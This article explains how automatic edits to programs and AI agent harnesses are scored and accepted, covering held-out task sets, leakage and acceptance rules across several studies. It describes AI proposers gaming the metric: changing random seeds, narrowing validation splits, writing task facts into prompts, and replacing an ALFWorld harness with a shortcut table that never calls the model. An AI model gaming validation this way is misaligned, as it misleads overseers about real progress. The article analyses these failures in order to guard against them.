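# Held-out validation as the gate for automatically generated changes to code, prompts and agent configurations

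## How automatic edits are proposed, scored and kept

A validation gate is an automatic step that decides whether a software system keeps a proposed change. The change may be to an ordinary program, an AI agent's written instructions, or the code that connects the agent's model to its tools. These changes come from a machine, usually a large language model with tools for reading and editing files and running commands, which can produce hundreds in a weekend. The gate runs the changed version on a set of tasks, compares its score with that of the current version, and keeps the change if the comparison is favorable. Otherwise, the system reverts to the current version.

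### The loop and its terms

Suppose a firm has an AI agent that fixes bugs in its billing software. The agent's language model comes from an outside supplier and does not change. The firm can change any part of the *harness*, which is everything around the model that makes it an agent (the prompt, the tools, the memory and the control code). The firm also has 200 old bug reports, each with tests that show whether a fix works.

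A second model reads the logs of failed repairs, in which the agent often stops without running the tests. It adds a line to the agent's prompt telling it to run the full test suite before finishing. This second model is the *proposer*, a term that also covers search procedures that don't use a language model. The current agent is the *incumbent*, and the incumbent with the new line in its prompt is the *candidate*.

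Before any edits were proposed, the firm divided its 200 reports into three sets. Fifty form the *development set*, for which the proposer may study the bug, the attempted repair, the error messages and the result. (Some papers call these tasks "held-in".) Another fifty form the *selection set*, which the proposer never sees. The gate uses only this set to decide whether to keep an edit. The last hundred form the *audit set*, which the firm uses only to measure performance, not to propose or select edits.

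On the selection set, the incumbent fixes 27 bugs and the candidate fixes 30. The gate decides whether to accept the candidate using an *acceptance rule*, an exact condition on the scores. The simplest rule is *greedy acceptance*, which accepts any candidate whose measured score is higher than the incumbent's. Under this rule, the line stays in the prompt, and the candidate becomes the incumbent that the next proposal has to beat.

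The candidate's margin of three is the difference between the seven bugs that only it fixed and the four that only the incumbent fixed. Those eleven are the *discordant tasks*; on the other 39, both versions succeeded or both failed. On the audit set of 100 bugs, the incumbent fixed 54 and the candidate 56. The gain was six percentage points on the gate's 50 tasks but two on the audit set, and the four-point difference is the *overstatement*. The audit figure is itself only an estimate of the true effect, which is the effect on all the bugs the agent will ever encounter. If the true effect is zero or negative, accepting the candidate was a *false promotion*, whatever the two scores were.

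The next night, the proposer generates another edit that builds on the line that passed, and the gate runs the same fifty tasks again. Reusing the tasks in this way is called *adaptive reuse*.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of the field, put the loop into two lines of notation. An update mechanism $U$ takes the current agent $A_t$, the record of its actions $\tau_t$ and the feedback $f_t$, and produces a candidate $\tilde{A}_{t+1} = U(A_t, \tau_t, f_t)$. Then

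$$A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{A}_{t+1} & \text{if the candidate is accepted,} \\ A_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The notation leaves "accepted" undefined, and a good part of what can go wrong with a gate lies in that word.

The same survey sorts edits to an agent by depth. The shallowest edits change its memory, tools, context or skills (reusable written procedures). Deeper ones change the control code, the workflow or how several agents divide the work, and the deepest change the model's parameters. The harness, in the broad sense used here, includes everything except the parameters. Deeper edits can affect more of the agent's decisions and are harder to trace or undo.

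Zhou and colleagues distinguish all of these from edits to the program that the agent is working on, and a gate has to check the two kinds of edit differently. A test suite can check a patch to billing software directly, at least for the behaviour that the tests exercise. A new line in the agent's prompt has no test suite and is good only if later repairs go better, so the gate has to run the whole agent on tasks that stand in for those repairs. This can be expensive. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, where the best-scoring version so far writes its own successor, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) put the cost of a 15-round run at about $7,000. The expense makes it tempting to use the same tasks to build the edits, choose among them and report the result, which Zhou and colleagues warn can make adaptation to an evaluator look like general progress.

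### Autoresearch, the loop in three files

*Autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small public code repository, is about the simplest version of the loop possible. Andrej Karpathy had been running the loop by hand. In the notes to *nanochat*, his kit for training small language models cheaply, he described changing something in the code, training a 12-layer model for about five minutes, and checking whether the change helped. *Autoresearch* has a coding agent run this routine overnight.

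The agent may edit one file, `train.py`, which holds the model, the optimizer and the training loop. It may not change `prepare.py`, which holds the data preparation and the evaluation. The human edits a third file, `program.md`, which is a page of plain-English instructions. Each experiment trains a small language model for exactly five minutes on a single GPU. The evaluation code then calculates validation bits per byte, which is roughly how many bits the trained model needs per byte to encode text it did not train on. Lower is better. Counting per byte rather than per token (the word fragments that a model reads) keeps results comparable when the agent changes the vocabulary. The fixed training time keeps them comparable when the agent changes the model's size. At this pace the agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight.

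The agent keeps or reverts edits using Git, the standard tool for recording versions of code. Under the instructions in one modified copy of *autoresearch*, which follow Karpathy's closely on this point, the agent commits its edit to a branch, runs the training script, and records the result in a table with the status keep, discard or crash. The branch advances if the edit is kept; otherwise the agent resets it to where it was before the edit. The tip of the branch is therefore the incumbent, and the candidate is one commit beyond it. A run that takes more than ten minutes counts as a failure. The agent must not pause to ask whether to continue, since "the human might be asleep".

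This gate is looser than it looks because the agent that proposes the edits also applies the acceptance rule, which leaves room for judgment. Under the rule, an improvement of 0.001 is probably not worth keeping if it adds twenty lines of hacky code, but is worth keeping if it comes from deleting code. The owner of the modified copy also changed the rule so that a score worse by less than 0.003 can pass if training speeds up by more than a quarter. Only a written prohibition keeps the agent out of the evaluation file. Every experiment of the night reuses the validation text as the selection set, and the loop has no audit set.

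The results that made the method famous came from a bigger effort than the one in the public files. *The Karpathy Loop*, a Fortune article (Kahn, 2026), reported 700 experiments in two days and 20 changes that improved training, or one for every 35 experiments. When Karpathy applied the same 20 changes to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. Seven hundred five-minute runs, one after another, would take 58 hours, so either the runs were shorter or the agent had more than one GPU. In his notes to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy credits "a private version of autoresearch".

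The leaderboard ranks how long a machine with eight GPUs takes to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. According to those notes, the agent found its changes on a 12-layer model. Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer model, which could then reach the target with less training data, and the time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

That transfer is the best evidence in the episode, because the loop had not been selecting on the larger model. Karpathy trained it five times and got an average of 0.2690 on CORE, a composite of 22 evaluations, where GPT-2 scores 0.2565. This comes close to an audit, but only of the 20 changes together. A few of them could be useless or mildly harmful and the total gain would still be 11%. (*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), which applies the same keep-or-revert rule against a "current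 champion", runs one experiment at a time so that each result can be attributed to one change.) Karpathy also had the final say, since the leaderboard's rules let him reject a gain if the code is "gnarly" or too esoteric. He said he confined the agent to one file partly to keep its edits reviewable, and one person can read 20 changes to a program of some 630 lines.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search over model designs and settings that large laboratories have used for years. Kahn quotes his reply that the older methods were far weaker, because here a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. A second round gives him some support. It cut the leaderboard time again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65, and some of the changes he listed from it were new pieces of model architecture, not just adjusted settings (achierius and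 karpathy, 2026). However, he had told the agent which other project to look to for ideas.

Karpathy also claimed more broadly that "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate" can be optimized in the same way. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, soon tried a variant on a template parser, an ordinary program with no machine learning in it, using a script that ran the test suite and a speed benchmark. The software developer Simon Willison reported that this produced 93 commits from around 120 experiments, including a change that cut parsing time by about 12%. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) lists versions for half a dozen other coding agents and settings, all based on the same four steps: modify, verify, keep or discard, and repeat.

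Several later projects added the held-out test data that the original lacked. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which adapts Karpathy's instructions to medical models, withholds the test data until the loop has ended. Bespoke Labs built a benchmark of 29 research tasks on which agents work for 24 hours to improve a validation score they can see, while a hidden test score measures their actual progress. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) also added a held-out split, and notes that people who scaled up the loop had already identified gaming of the validation metric as its central weakness.

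### From proof to measurement

The strictest design for a self-improving program had no use for scores at all. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher reasons from axioms about the hardware, the program's own initial code, the environment and a utility function, typically the reward that the machine can expect from the present moment $t$ to the end of its life $T$:

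$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \,\middle|\, s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$, and $E_\mu$ the expectation over whatever is uncertain about how the environment will react. The searcher tries pairs of a new program and an attempted proof. It switches to the new program when it has a proof that switching now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The proof only has to establish which utility is higher, without calculating either. Leaving the code as it is includes continuing to search and perhaps finding something better later, so a proved switch also has higher utility than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine cannot get stuck on a local maximum, a version that is better than its near neighbours but still far from the best.

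The Gödel machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove, whether it lacks the axioms or the time. Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) that practical implementations did not yet exist. Such proofs look no more practical for agents that use a language model, because nobody can write down axioms that imply that a line about running the tests will make the billing agent fix more bugs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call such proofs impossible in practice. They keep the self-rewriting but replace the proof with benchmark results. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces a small family of agents to the same ancestor.

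A proof covers every case that the axioms allow, and a measurement covers the cases that somebody ran. For the billing agent that means fifty bugs, once each. A proof can mislead only if the axioms are wrong about the world, whereas a score can mislead when nothing is wrong, by luck. Karpathy's own notes contain a good example. Before autoresearch came into it, he trained one version of the 24-layer model seven times with the identical command. The CORE scores ran from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and three of the seven fell short of GPT-2's mark. A gate that trained the model once would have turned this version down or let it through depending on the day. (Validation bits per byte, the number that autoresearch uses, is less noisy, according to the same notes.)

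The greedy loop also accepts any edit that scores higher now, without comparing it with the option of waiting for a better one. Zhang and colleagues concede that a system guided by measured results may get stuck on a local optimum.

The Gödel machine doesn't guarantee that a change is an improvement, because a proof of higher utility is only as good as the utility function someone wrote. Zhang and colleagues rely on a similar link, since their key assumption is that a higher benchmark score means better coding ability. Schmidhuber also acknowledged that no theorem is certain on real, error-prone hardware, and that a realistic machine would work with statements that hold with some probability. Autoresearch, by contrast, compares two numbers and attaches no probability to the result.

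A proposer can also raise the score without improving anything. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) mentions changing random seeds and narrowing validation splits as known ways to do this. A person reading the edit would probably catch either one, and a person can read 20 edits. Karpathy's repository opens with a mock-historical note from a future in which the code has reached its 10,205th generation and nobody understands it any more. People stop reading the edits long before that, which leaves the question of when a better score alone justifies keeping a change.

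## What it means for a test set to be held out

A higher score on tasks that the proposer has studied proves little, because the proposer may have written the answers into the candidate. The usual remedy is to score candidates on tasks held out from the editing process. But researchers use "held out" for three different conditions, and a set of tasks can meet one but not another.

### Hidden, uninvolved and representative

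A set of tasks is *hidden* if the proposer never sees the tasks or their traces (the step-by-step logs of the agent's attempts). It is *uninvolved* if its results never influence which candidate the system keeps. It is *representative* if its tasks resemble those the system will handle in use.

The billing firm's selection and audit sets are both hidden, but only the selection set is involved, since the gate uses it to decide which changes to accept. Either set may still be unrepresentative. If all 200 old bug reports concern invoices and the firm then sets the agent to work on refunds, the audit score accurately measures how well the agent handles invoice bugs, but not how well it handles refunds.

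Validation tasks can influence the changes made to an agent even when their content is hidden. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) evolved the harness of a coding agent over several rounds, using GitHub issues from SWE-rebench, a collection that gains new tasks every month. They used 110 issues for training, 50 for validation and 108 for the final test. After each round, the proposer sees its validation score and the identifiers of the validation tasks that its latest edit fixed or broke, but never the content of those tasks. The researchers also use the validation score to choose the final harness. They warn that because of these two uses, the score can overstate performance on new tasks, so they take their results from the test tasks.

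A test set can also be hidden and uninvolved without being representative. In *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) studied agents that choose a tool by comparing the user's request with a short description of each tool. The agents chose either from a fixed list of 3 to 15 tools or from 20 candidates that a search step had picked from about 16,000. A language model rewrote the tools' placeholder descriptions without seeing any of the agent's mistakes. On held-out requests, the rewrites lowered the score by 0.8 to 1.4 points with the fixed list and raised it by 1.5 to 2.1 points with the search step. A gate that tested on fixed lists would therefore reject descriptions that help an agent that searches, even if no requests had leaked.

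Conversely, tasks can be perfectly representative and completely exposed. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents played unfamiliar video games and rewrote their own tools and notes while playing. Each agent's score came from the game it was adapting to. That score is a reasonable measure if the aim is to win that game, but it gives little information about how the agent would do in other games.

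### Self-Harness

In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a set that they call held-out, which is hidden but helps decide which changes are accepted. The same fixed language model runs the agent and proposes changes to the agent's harness, which starts with little more than a short prompt and tools for handling files and running commands.

Each round starts by running the incumbent on a development set (their "held-in" split) and on the held-out split. The evaluation system then sorts the failures on the development set. It gives each failed attempt $r_i$ a signature

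$$\phi(r_i) = (c_i, q_i, m_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the reason the task's checker rejected the result, $q_i$ is how the agent's behaviour contributed to that, and $m_i$ is the general mechanism behind the behaviour. Two failures belong to the same cluster only if all three parts match. For instance, two attempts may both run out of time, one because the agent kept exploring after it had found what it needed and the other because it kept repeating a broken command. They have the same $c$ but need different edits.

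The proposer receives the clusters, with large and fixable ones first. It also gets a list of the harness parts it may edit, records of behaviour that already works, and summaries of earlier attempts. It writes $K$ edits, each aimed at a particular mechanism and limited to the part of the harness that the fix requires.

The gate then tries every candidate twice on each task in both splits. If $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ is the candidate's gain over the incumbent on the development set and $\Delta_{\text{ho}}$ its gain on the held-out split, the gate accepts the candidate when

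$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_{\text{ho}} \ge 0, \qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}}, \Delta_{\text{ho}}) > 0.$$

An edit passes if neither split gets worse and at least one gets better. If it adds five successful attempts on the development set but loses one on the held-out split, it fails, even though the total is higher. An edit that adds one success on the development set and leaves the held-out result unchanged passes, so a candidate can be accepted without any gain on the tasks that the proposer hasn't seen.

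When several edits pass in the same round, the system merges them into the next incumbent. The published algorithm never tests the merged harness against the old one, so edits that each helped alone could still interfere with each other.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Zhang and colleagues used 64 of its tasks. The success rate of the model MiniMax M2.5 rose from 43.0% to 50.0% on the development set and from 40.5% to 61.9% on the held-out split. The held-out percentages correspond to 21 tasks, each tried twice, with 17 successes in 42 attempts before and 26 after. The nine extra successes could come from as few as five tasks.

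Zhang and colleagues state that the promotion gate uses the held-out split, and there is no further set used only for measurement. The 61.9% is therefore a selection score. The gate kept the edits that did well on those 42 attempts, and some of them may have done well by luck. Zhang and colleagues also count it in the method's favour that no promoted harness got worse on either split, but this is close to a restatement of the gate's rule, which rejects any edit that makes either split worse.

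Two of the three models gained more on the held-out tasks, which the proposer never saw, than on the development tasks, whose failures it was trying to fix. MiniMax M2.5 gained 21 points on the held-out tasks and 7 on the development tasks, GLM-5 gained 14 and 9, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained 14 and 21. The first two results are a reason for caution, because one would expect edits to help most on the failures that prompted them. The held-out tasks may have been easier to fix, but a gate that selects partly on 42 noisy attempts would also produce this pattern.

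Luck is unlikely to explain the largest result that Zhang and colleagues report. On AppWorld, where agents run errands through simulated apps such as Venmo and Spotify, GLM-5's score rose from 44.4% to 85.0% across 180 tasks. Half of the tasks were held out, and scores rose on both halves. One of the edits told the agent to read every page of a list of records before changing anything. In one example, the original agent had read only the first page of transactions. The same instruction would help with any app that splits its records into pages. A fresh set of AppWorld tasks would very likely show some gain, but without one, nobody knows how much of the 40-point gain would remain.

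### The same benchmark with an audit set

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has the same 89 tasks with 28 of them repaired. They gave the proposer 45 tasks to learn from, chose the best harness on another 10, and kept the remaining 34 only for testing. Three models averaged 63.2% on the test tasks with the original harness and the same with the evolved one.

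Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With 34 tasks and two runs, one attempt is worth about 1.5 points, so neither change is larger than a single attempt. With ten rounds instead of five, Opus ended 0.3 points below the original harness.

They also compared harness evolution with using the same amount of computation to try each task several times. For this comparison, they used all 89 tasks for both the search and the final score, as in earlier work. The first column below gives the share of tasks solved when the agent has no access to the tests that mark its work. If a method makes several independent attempts, the agent has to pick its own best one. The second column gives the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, with the test results available as feedback.

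| Method | Without tests | At least one success in five, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2 | (67.6 in one attempt) |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Successive attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A separate harness evolved for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Evolving one harness for all the tasks came last in both columns. With the tests available, a single attempt with an evolved harness succeeded 69.7% of the time, 2.1 points better than the original harness, even on the tasks used for the search. The rate reached 79.0% only when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. A team that evolved a harness on its own tasks and then counted every task it had ever solved could easily mistake the gain from repeated attempts for an improvement in the harness.

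The comparison with repeated attempts weakens the case for harness evolution less than it first appears to. Making five attempts per task takes five times as much computation on every future task and requires a way to recognize a good answer. Finding a better harness takes a lot of computation once, but the harness then helps on later tasks without adding more. This benefit depends on the harness working on new tasks, so the result on the 34 test tasks is more important than the comparison.

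Some of the edits could not have transferred to other tasks. In the runs that evolved a separate harness for each task, the proposer often wrote facts about that task into the prompt. One Terminal-Bench task is to count the tokens in part of a dataset, and the new prompt for it contained the dataset's configuration and column names. In the Self-Harness experiment, MiniMax M2.5 had failed the same task because it explored the dataset until time ran out. It succeeded under a harness with an instruction to create the required output file early, and that instruction could help on many tasks.

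General instructions don't guarantee a better score either. When Wang and colleagues evolved one harness for many tasks, the proposer also added rules about producing the output early and rechecking the task's constraints before finishing. These rules read well and were much like the ones that Self-Harness promoted, but the score on the 34 tasks did not change.

The results on video games were very different. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, and its score rewards finishing levels in few moves. The agents started from VISTA, a strong harness for such games, with its memory features switched off. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could not change the harness and 77.5 when it could write its own notes, skills and tools during play. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra cleared only one of six levels in 1,415 moves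 when it could change only its notes. When it could write tools, it wrote a program to compare the symbols on the screen and finished all six levels in 256 moves. The gains were smaller on five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, at 13% for Opus and 8.5% for GPT-5.4.

These gains are large, but they show only that an agent can adapt its harness to the game it is playing. Wang and colleagues did not test, or aim to test, whether a harness evolved on one game helps on another.

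### Why the two studies differ

The studies differ in too many other ways to conclude from the audit set that the Self-Harness gains were illusory.

The starting harness explains less than one might expect, because both Terminal-Bench experiments began with a minimal one that left obvious things to add. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell tool and a basic prompt are already enough for most tasks that current models can solve. If so, a better harness would help little.

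How much a change helps depends on the model. A model that often forgets to write its output file, for example, has more to gain from a reminder. The evidence that weaker models gain more is mixed, though. The three models in the Self-Harness study started at between 18% and 46% on Terminal-Bench, whereas those in the study by Wang and colleagues started at between 57% and 76%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which had the lowest starting score in the Self-Harness study, gained the most on Terminal-Bench, but GPT-5.4 mini, which had the lowest in the other study, got worse on the test tasks.

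The number of validation tasks may matter more. With ten tasks, each task is worth ten points, so a harness that is truly five points better will often score below a worse one. The flat test score could mean that no evolved harness was better than the original, or that one was and ten tasks were too few to identify it. A true gain of a few points could also fail to show up on 34 test tasks.

Wang, Ge and colleagues provide some evidence for this possibility. With 50 validation tasks, they ran Meta-Harness, an existing method in which the proposer can read the code, scores and traces of all earlier candidates. The score on their 108 test tasks rose from 33.95% to 39.20%. The harness from the last round reached only 35.80%, so most of the gain depended on using validation to pick an earlier round. This is one run of one method, on a different benchmark and with a model whose starting score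 was much lower than those in the flat result, but the gain was on tasks that were both hidden and uninvolved. *HarnessCompass* (2026) likewise used only 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, for its search and left the other 450 for measurement.

| Study | Tasks the proposer learns from | Tasks that decide | Tasks that only measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | 43 | the same 43 and 21 others | none |
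| Wang and colleagues | 45 | 10 | 34 |
| Wang, Ge and colleagues | 110 | 50 | 108, plus 107 newer ones |
| *HarnessCompass* | 50 | the same 50 | 450 |

The 61.9% and the 63.2% can both be right because they measure different things. The first is a harness's score on tasks that helped to choose it, and the second is an average over tasks that played no part in the choice. Running the final Self-Harness version on a few dozen fresh tasks would show how much of its 21-point gain remains, and would take very little compute compared with the search.

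A drop in score from selection to audit does not by itself show what caused it. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models optimize harnesses, the final test score was lower than the best validation score in 115 of 162 runs. Picking the highest of several noisy validation scores would cause this, and so would test tasks that were harder than the validation tasks. *HarnessOpt-Bench* states that its data cannot separate the two causes.

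### How held-out tasks leak

So far the proposer has had no access to the hidden tasks. Keeping them hidden takes some work, because a coding agent reads files, runs commands and sometimes searches the web.

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, mainly studied how written value statements affect an agent's work. They had agents improve programs for six tasks over 15 sessions each. They kept the held-out data outside the agent's workspace, and a separate scorer ran every saved version on those data only after the run had ended, so no held-out result could influence a later edit. Their main result is the score of the last version, whatever it was.

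Before a run, three scripts scan the starting files for several kinds of leak:

- **Identifiers of held-out tasks.** A harness that can recognize a task can treat it as a special case. Names often describe the task as well. From "compile-compcert", a Terminal-Bench name, a proposer can guess that the agent will have to build the CompCert compiler.
- **High-precision numbers from answer keys.** One of the six tasks is to pack circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. For 26 circles the record is 2.635983085. A number like that is very unlikely to turn up in a file by chance, which makes it easy for a script to find.
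- **Code or descriptions that could rebuild the held-out split.** In the game 2048, the held-out set is 30 games with particular random seeds, so anyone who has the seeds and the game has the set.
- **Names of winning methods and tuned parameter values.** These don't reveal a task, but they hand the agent the result of somebody else's search.

The scripts check only the files that the agent starts with, so the agent could still bring something in later. Web search was available throughout, although the logs of the main runs contain no searches. The agent's instructions also told it not to read anything outside the workspace. Wang and colleagues removed a similar risk by switching off a component of their harness-evolution system that fetched outside harnesses already tuned for the benchmark.

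Near-duplicates are harder to catch, because two versions of the same problem may have no text in common. The best protection is to group similar tasks and keep each group in one set. One of Liang and colleagues' six tasks is to decide whether two shop listings describe the same product, and no product appears in both the development and held-out sets. They consider this the cleanest of their six tests. The other five scores are also called "held-out", but the splits behind them are looser. In circle packing, the agent works on odd numbers of circles and the held-out set has even ones, so every held-out problem is close to one the agent has seen. In a task about finding formulas that fit data, both sets contain the same 129 problems, and only the range of the inputs is new.

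Software bugs are most naturally split into training and test sets by repository or by date. Zhang and colleagues sampled their SWE-bench tasks in proportion to each repository's share of the benchmark, so the largest repositories probably supplied bugs to both sets. An edit that explains how to run one project's tests would then raise both scores, which makes the held-out score misleading unless the agent will keep working on that project. Wang, Ge and colleagues split by date instead, taking their test tasks from a later monthly release than any of the training tasks.

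The proposer's model, or the agent's, may have been trained on the benchmark. No scan of the workspace can find this leak, but dates also help here. Wang and colleagues mention it as a possible reason their models had so little left to gain on Terminal-Bench. The only sure protection is to use tasks newer than the model.

A held-out set can become part of the selection process even after the experiment is over. In the product-matching task, Liang and colleagues ran their best-performing instructions ten times. The average score was 66.65, below the three neural models from the literature that they compare it with, the best of which scored 70.13. The best run scored 76.00, above all three models. But picking out that run required the held-out scores, so 76.00 is a selection score, and the average is the better guide to what another run would achieve.

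### Shortcuts that work on both sides of the split

Keeping two halves of a benchmark completely separate doesn't remove quirks that both halves share. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The proposer turned a 66-line harness for a small language model into a 503-line program that never called the model. The program contained a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found and fixed recipes, such as using the fridge to cool something. It solved every task in the set used for the search.

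No held-out tasks had leaked, but ALFWorld builds its tasks from templates, and the same tricks work on held-out tasks built from the same templates. The evolved harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks in five of the 25 combinations of model, benchmark and method that Ding and colleagues tested, but not in this one. Whether the program is a cheat depends on its use, since it would be efficient and reliable in a house with the same 47 kinds of object in the usual places but nearly useless in any other.

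To measure how common this is, they had an AI agent find and disable shortcuts in each evolved harness, with a human reviewing its proposals. They then reran each harness. Among the 21 combinations with a statistically significant gain on the search tasks, shortcuts explained 54% of the gain on average. Extra computation, such as sampling several answers and taking a vote, explained another 14%. Shortcuts still appeared when the proposer received an overall validation score during the search.

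Held-out tasks are still necessary with this check. In two combinations on SWE-bench Verified, it found no shortcuts, but the evolved harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks. The edits were real attempts at improvement that happened to work only on the bugs in the search set.

The remaining remedy is to change the tasks themselves. *Bad Genius* (2026) keeps the original benchmark and adds altered but still valid versions of its tasks, to see whether a gain persists when the quirks change. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws every batch of training tasks from five benchmarks, so that an edit has to work in all of them, and then tests the result on five others. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026) uses separate sets for evolving, accepting and testing, and also measures transfer to other datasets.

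Wang, Ge and colleagues did something similar with their 107 newest tasks, which cover five programming languages, whereas the proposer had learned only from Python. Their best harness solved 37.7% of these tasks, and the strongest harness from an existing method solved 29.3%. On the Python test tasks, the scores were 42.3% and 39.2%, so the gap between the two harnesses was 3.1 points on familiar work and 8.4 points on unfamiliar work.

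## Acceptance rules in working systems, and what they let through

A gate needs an acceptance rule as well as suitable tasks. The rules in use define improvement differently, so one candidate can be accepted and another with the same score rejected.

### Two candidates with one score

In the billing example, the incumbent fixes 27 of the 50 bugs in the selection set. With the new line about running the tests, the agent fixes seven more bugs but fails on four that it used to fix. Suppose the proposer has written another edit that tells the agent to read the error log first. With that edit instead, the agent fixes three more bugs and still fixes the original 27, so both candidates score 30.

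*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares only the totals. Its gate accepts a candidate only if the candidate's total is higher than the incumbent's, so both edits would pass and a tie would fail. *VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule.

*CoTrace* (2026) describes a system for improving agents that work in a command-line terminal. Its gate counts the tasks that the candidate newly solves, $w$, and the tasks that it newly breaks, $\ell$, and accepts the candidate if $w > \ell$. It also accepts ties if the run had no technical faults. When each task gets a single pass or fail, $w - \ell$ equals the difference between the two totals, so the verdicts match SkillOpt's except on ties.

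*Branch2Skill* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows several metrics and accepts a candidate if none of them falls. If the firm's only metric is the total number of bugs fixed, both edits pass. Suppose instead that the firm tracks invoice bugs and tax bugs separately, and that the line about running the tests leads to seven more invoice bugs being fixed and four fewer tax bugs. The gate would then reject that line. Whether the rule prevents the loss of those four fixes depends on which metrics someone chose beforehand.

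The strictest rule of this group comes from Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*. Their gate tests each candidate on up to 18 tasks that the agent previously failed and up to 18 that it previously passed. It also runs the incumbent again on the same tasks, because an agent can fail today on a task that it passed yesterday. Let $F$ be the number of previously failed tasks that now succeed and $R$ the number of previously passed tasks that now fail. With $F_0$ and $R_0$ for the incumbent's rerun and $F(c)$ and $R(c)$ for the candidate, the gate requires

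$$(F(c)-F_0)-(R(c)-R_0)>0 \quad\text{and}\quad R(c)\le R_0.$$

The first condition requires a net gain. The second rules out any increase in failures among tasks that previously succeeded, however many other tasks the candidate fixes. Together they accept the edit about the error log and reject the line about running the tests.

The stricter rule also rejects some harmless edits. Suppose each of the billing agent's 27 successes has a 5% chance of failing on any rerun. A harmless edit would then show more failures than the incumbent's rerun, and be rejected, about 37% of the time. The stricter rule is worth this loss if a new failure costs the firm more than an old one, as it may when customers already rely on the agent for those 27 kinds of repair.

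Nakajima (2026), in *Regimes*, puts several filters in a row. His system repairs an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. A language model writes a patch aimed at the most common kind of failure, and the patch then has to get through four filters:

1. A static check looks for forbidden imports, wrong function signatures and overlong additions to the prompt.
2. The patch has to run in a sandbox without crashing.
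3. On 50 development questions, the targeted kind of failure has to become rarer and the overall score must not fall.
4. On 100 held-out questions, the overall score must not fall.

A patch that leaves the held-out score unchanged gets through. (Self-Harness also accepts an unchanged held-out score, provided that the development score rises.)

The table shows the verdicts on the two billing edits and on a third candidate that fixes two bugs and introduces two. The verdicts hold if the incumbent's rerun gives the same results as before. For Regimes, the table covers only the last filter.

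| System | 3 fixed, none broken | 7 fixed, 4 broken | 2 fixed, 2 broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt, VACE | accept | accept | reject |
| CoTrace | accept | accept | accept if the run was clean |
| Branch2Skill | accept | accept unless a chosen metric fell | accept unless a chosen metric fell |
| GRASP | accept | reject | reject |
| Regimes | accept | accept | accept |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | keep in archive | keep in archive | keep in archive |

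The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-rewriting coding agent by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, adds every new version to an archive as long as it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than existing ones. It then picks parents for the next versions at random, favouring those with high scores and few offspring, so a low score makes a version less likely to have descendants but doesn't remove it. This helps avoid the local optima that trap a greedy loop. In the published run, the best agent's ancestors include versions that scored lower than their own parents, which a greedy gate would have rejected.

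The self-improving coding agent of Robeyns and colleagues also keeps its old versions, but the best one so far always writes the next, so in practice this is much closer to greedy acceptance. An archive also only postpones the final choice, since a team will normally use the agent with the highest score.

### How SkillOpt edits one document

The skill in SkillOpt is a single text document, which the system puts into the agent's context before each task. The agent's model and the rest of the harness stay fixed. Yang and colleagues divide the tasks into development, selection and audit sets, by default in the ratio 2:1:7, and repeat the following steps:

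1. The agent attempts 40 development tasks with the current skill, and the benchmark's own checker scores each attempt.
2. The proposer, a second model, reads the failures and the successes separately, in groups of eight. It looks for patterns that a group has in common and suggests passages to add, delete or replace.
3. The proposer merges and ranks its suggestions and applies only the best few. The limit starts at four edits and later drops to two.
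4. The agent attempts the selection set with the edited skill. If the total is strictly higher than before, the edited skill becomes the incumbent.
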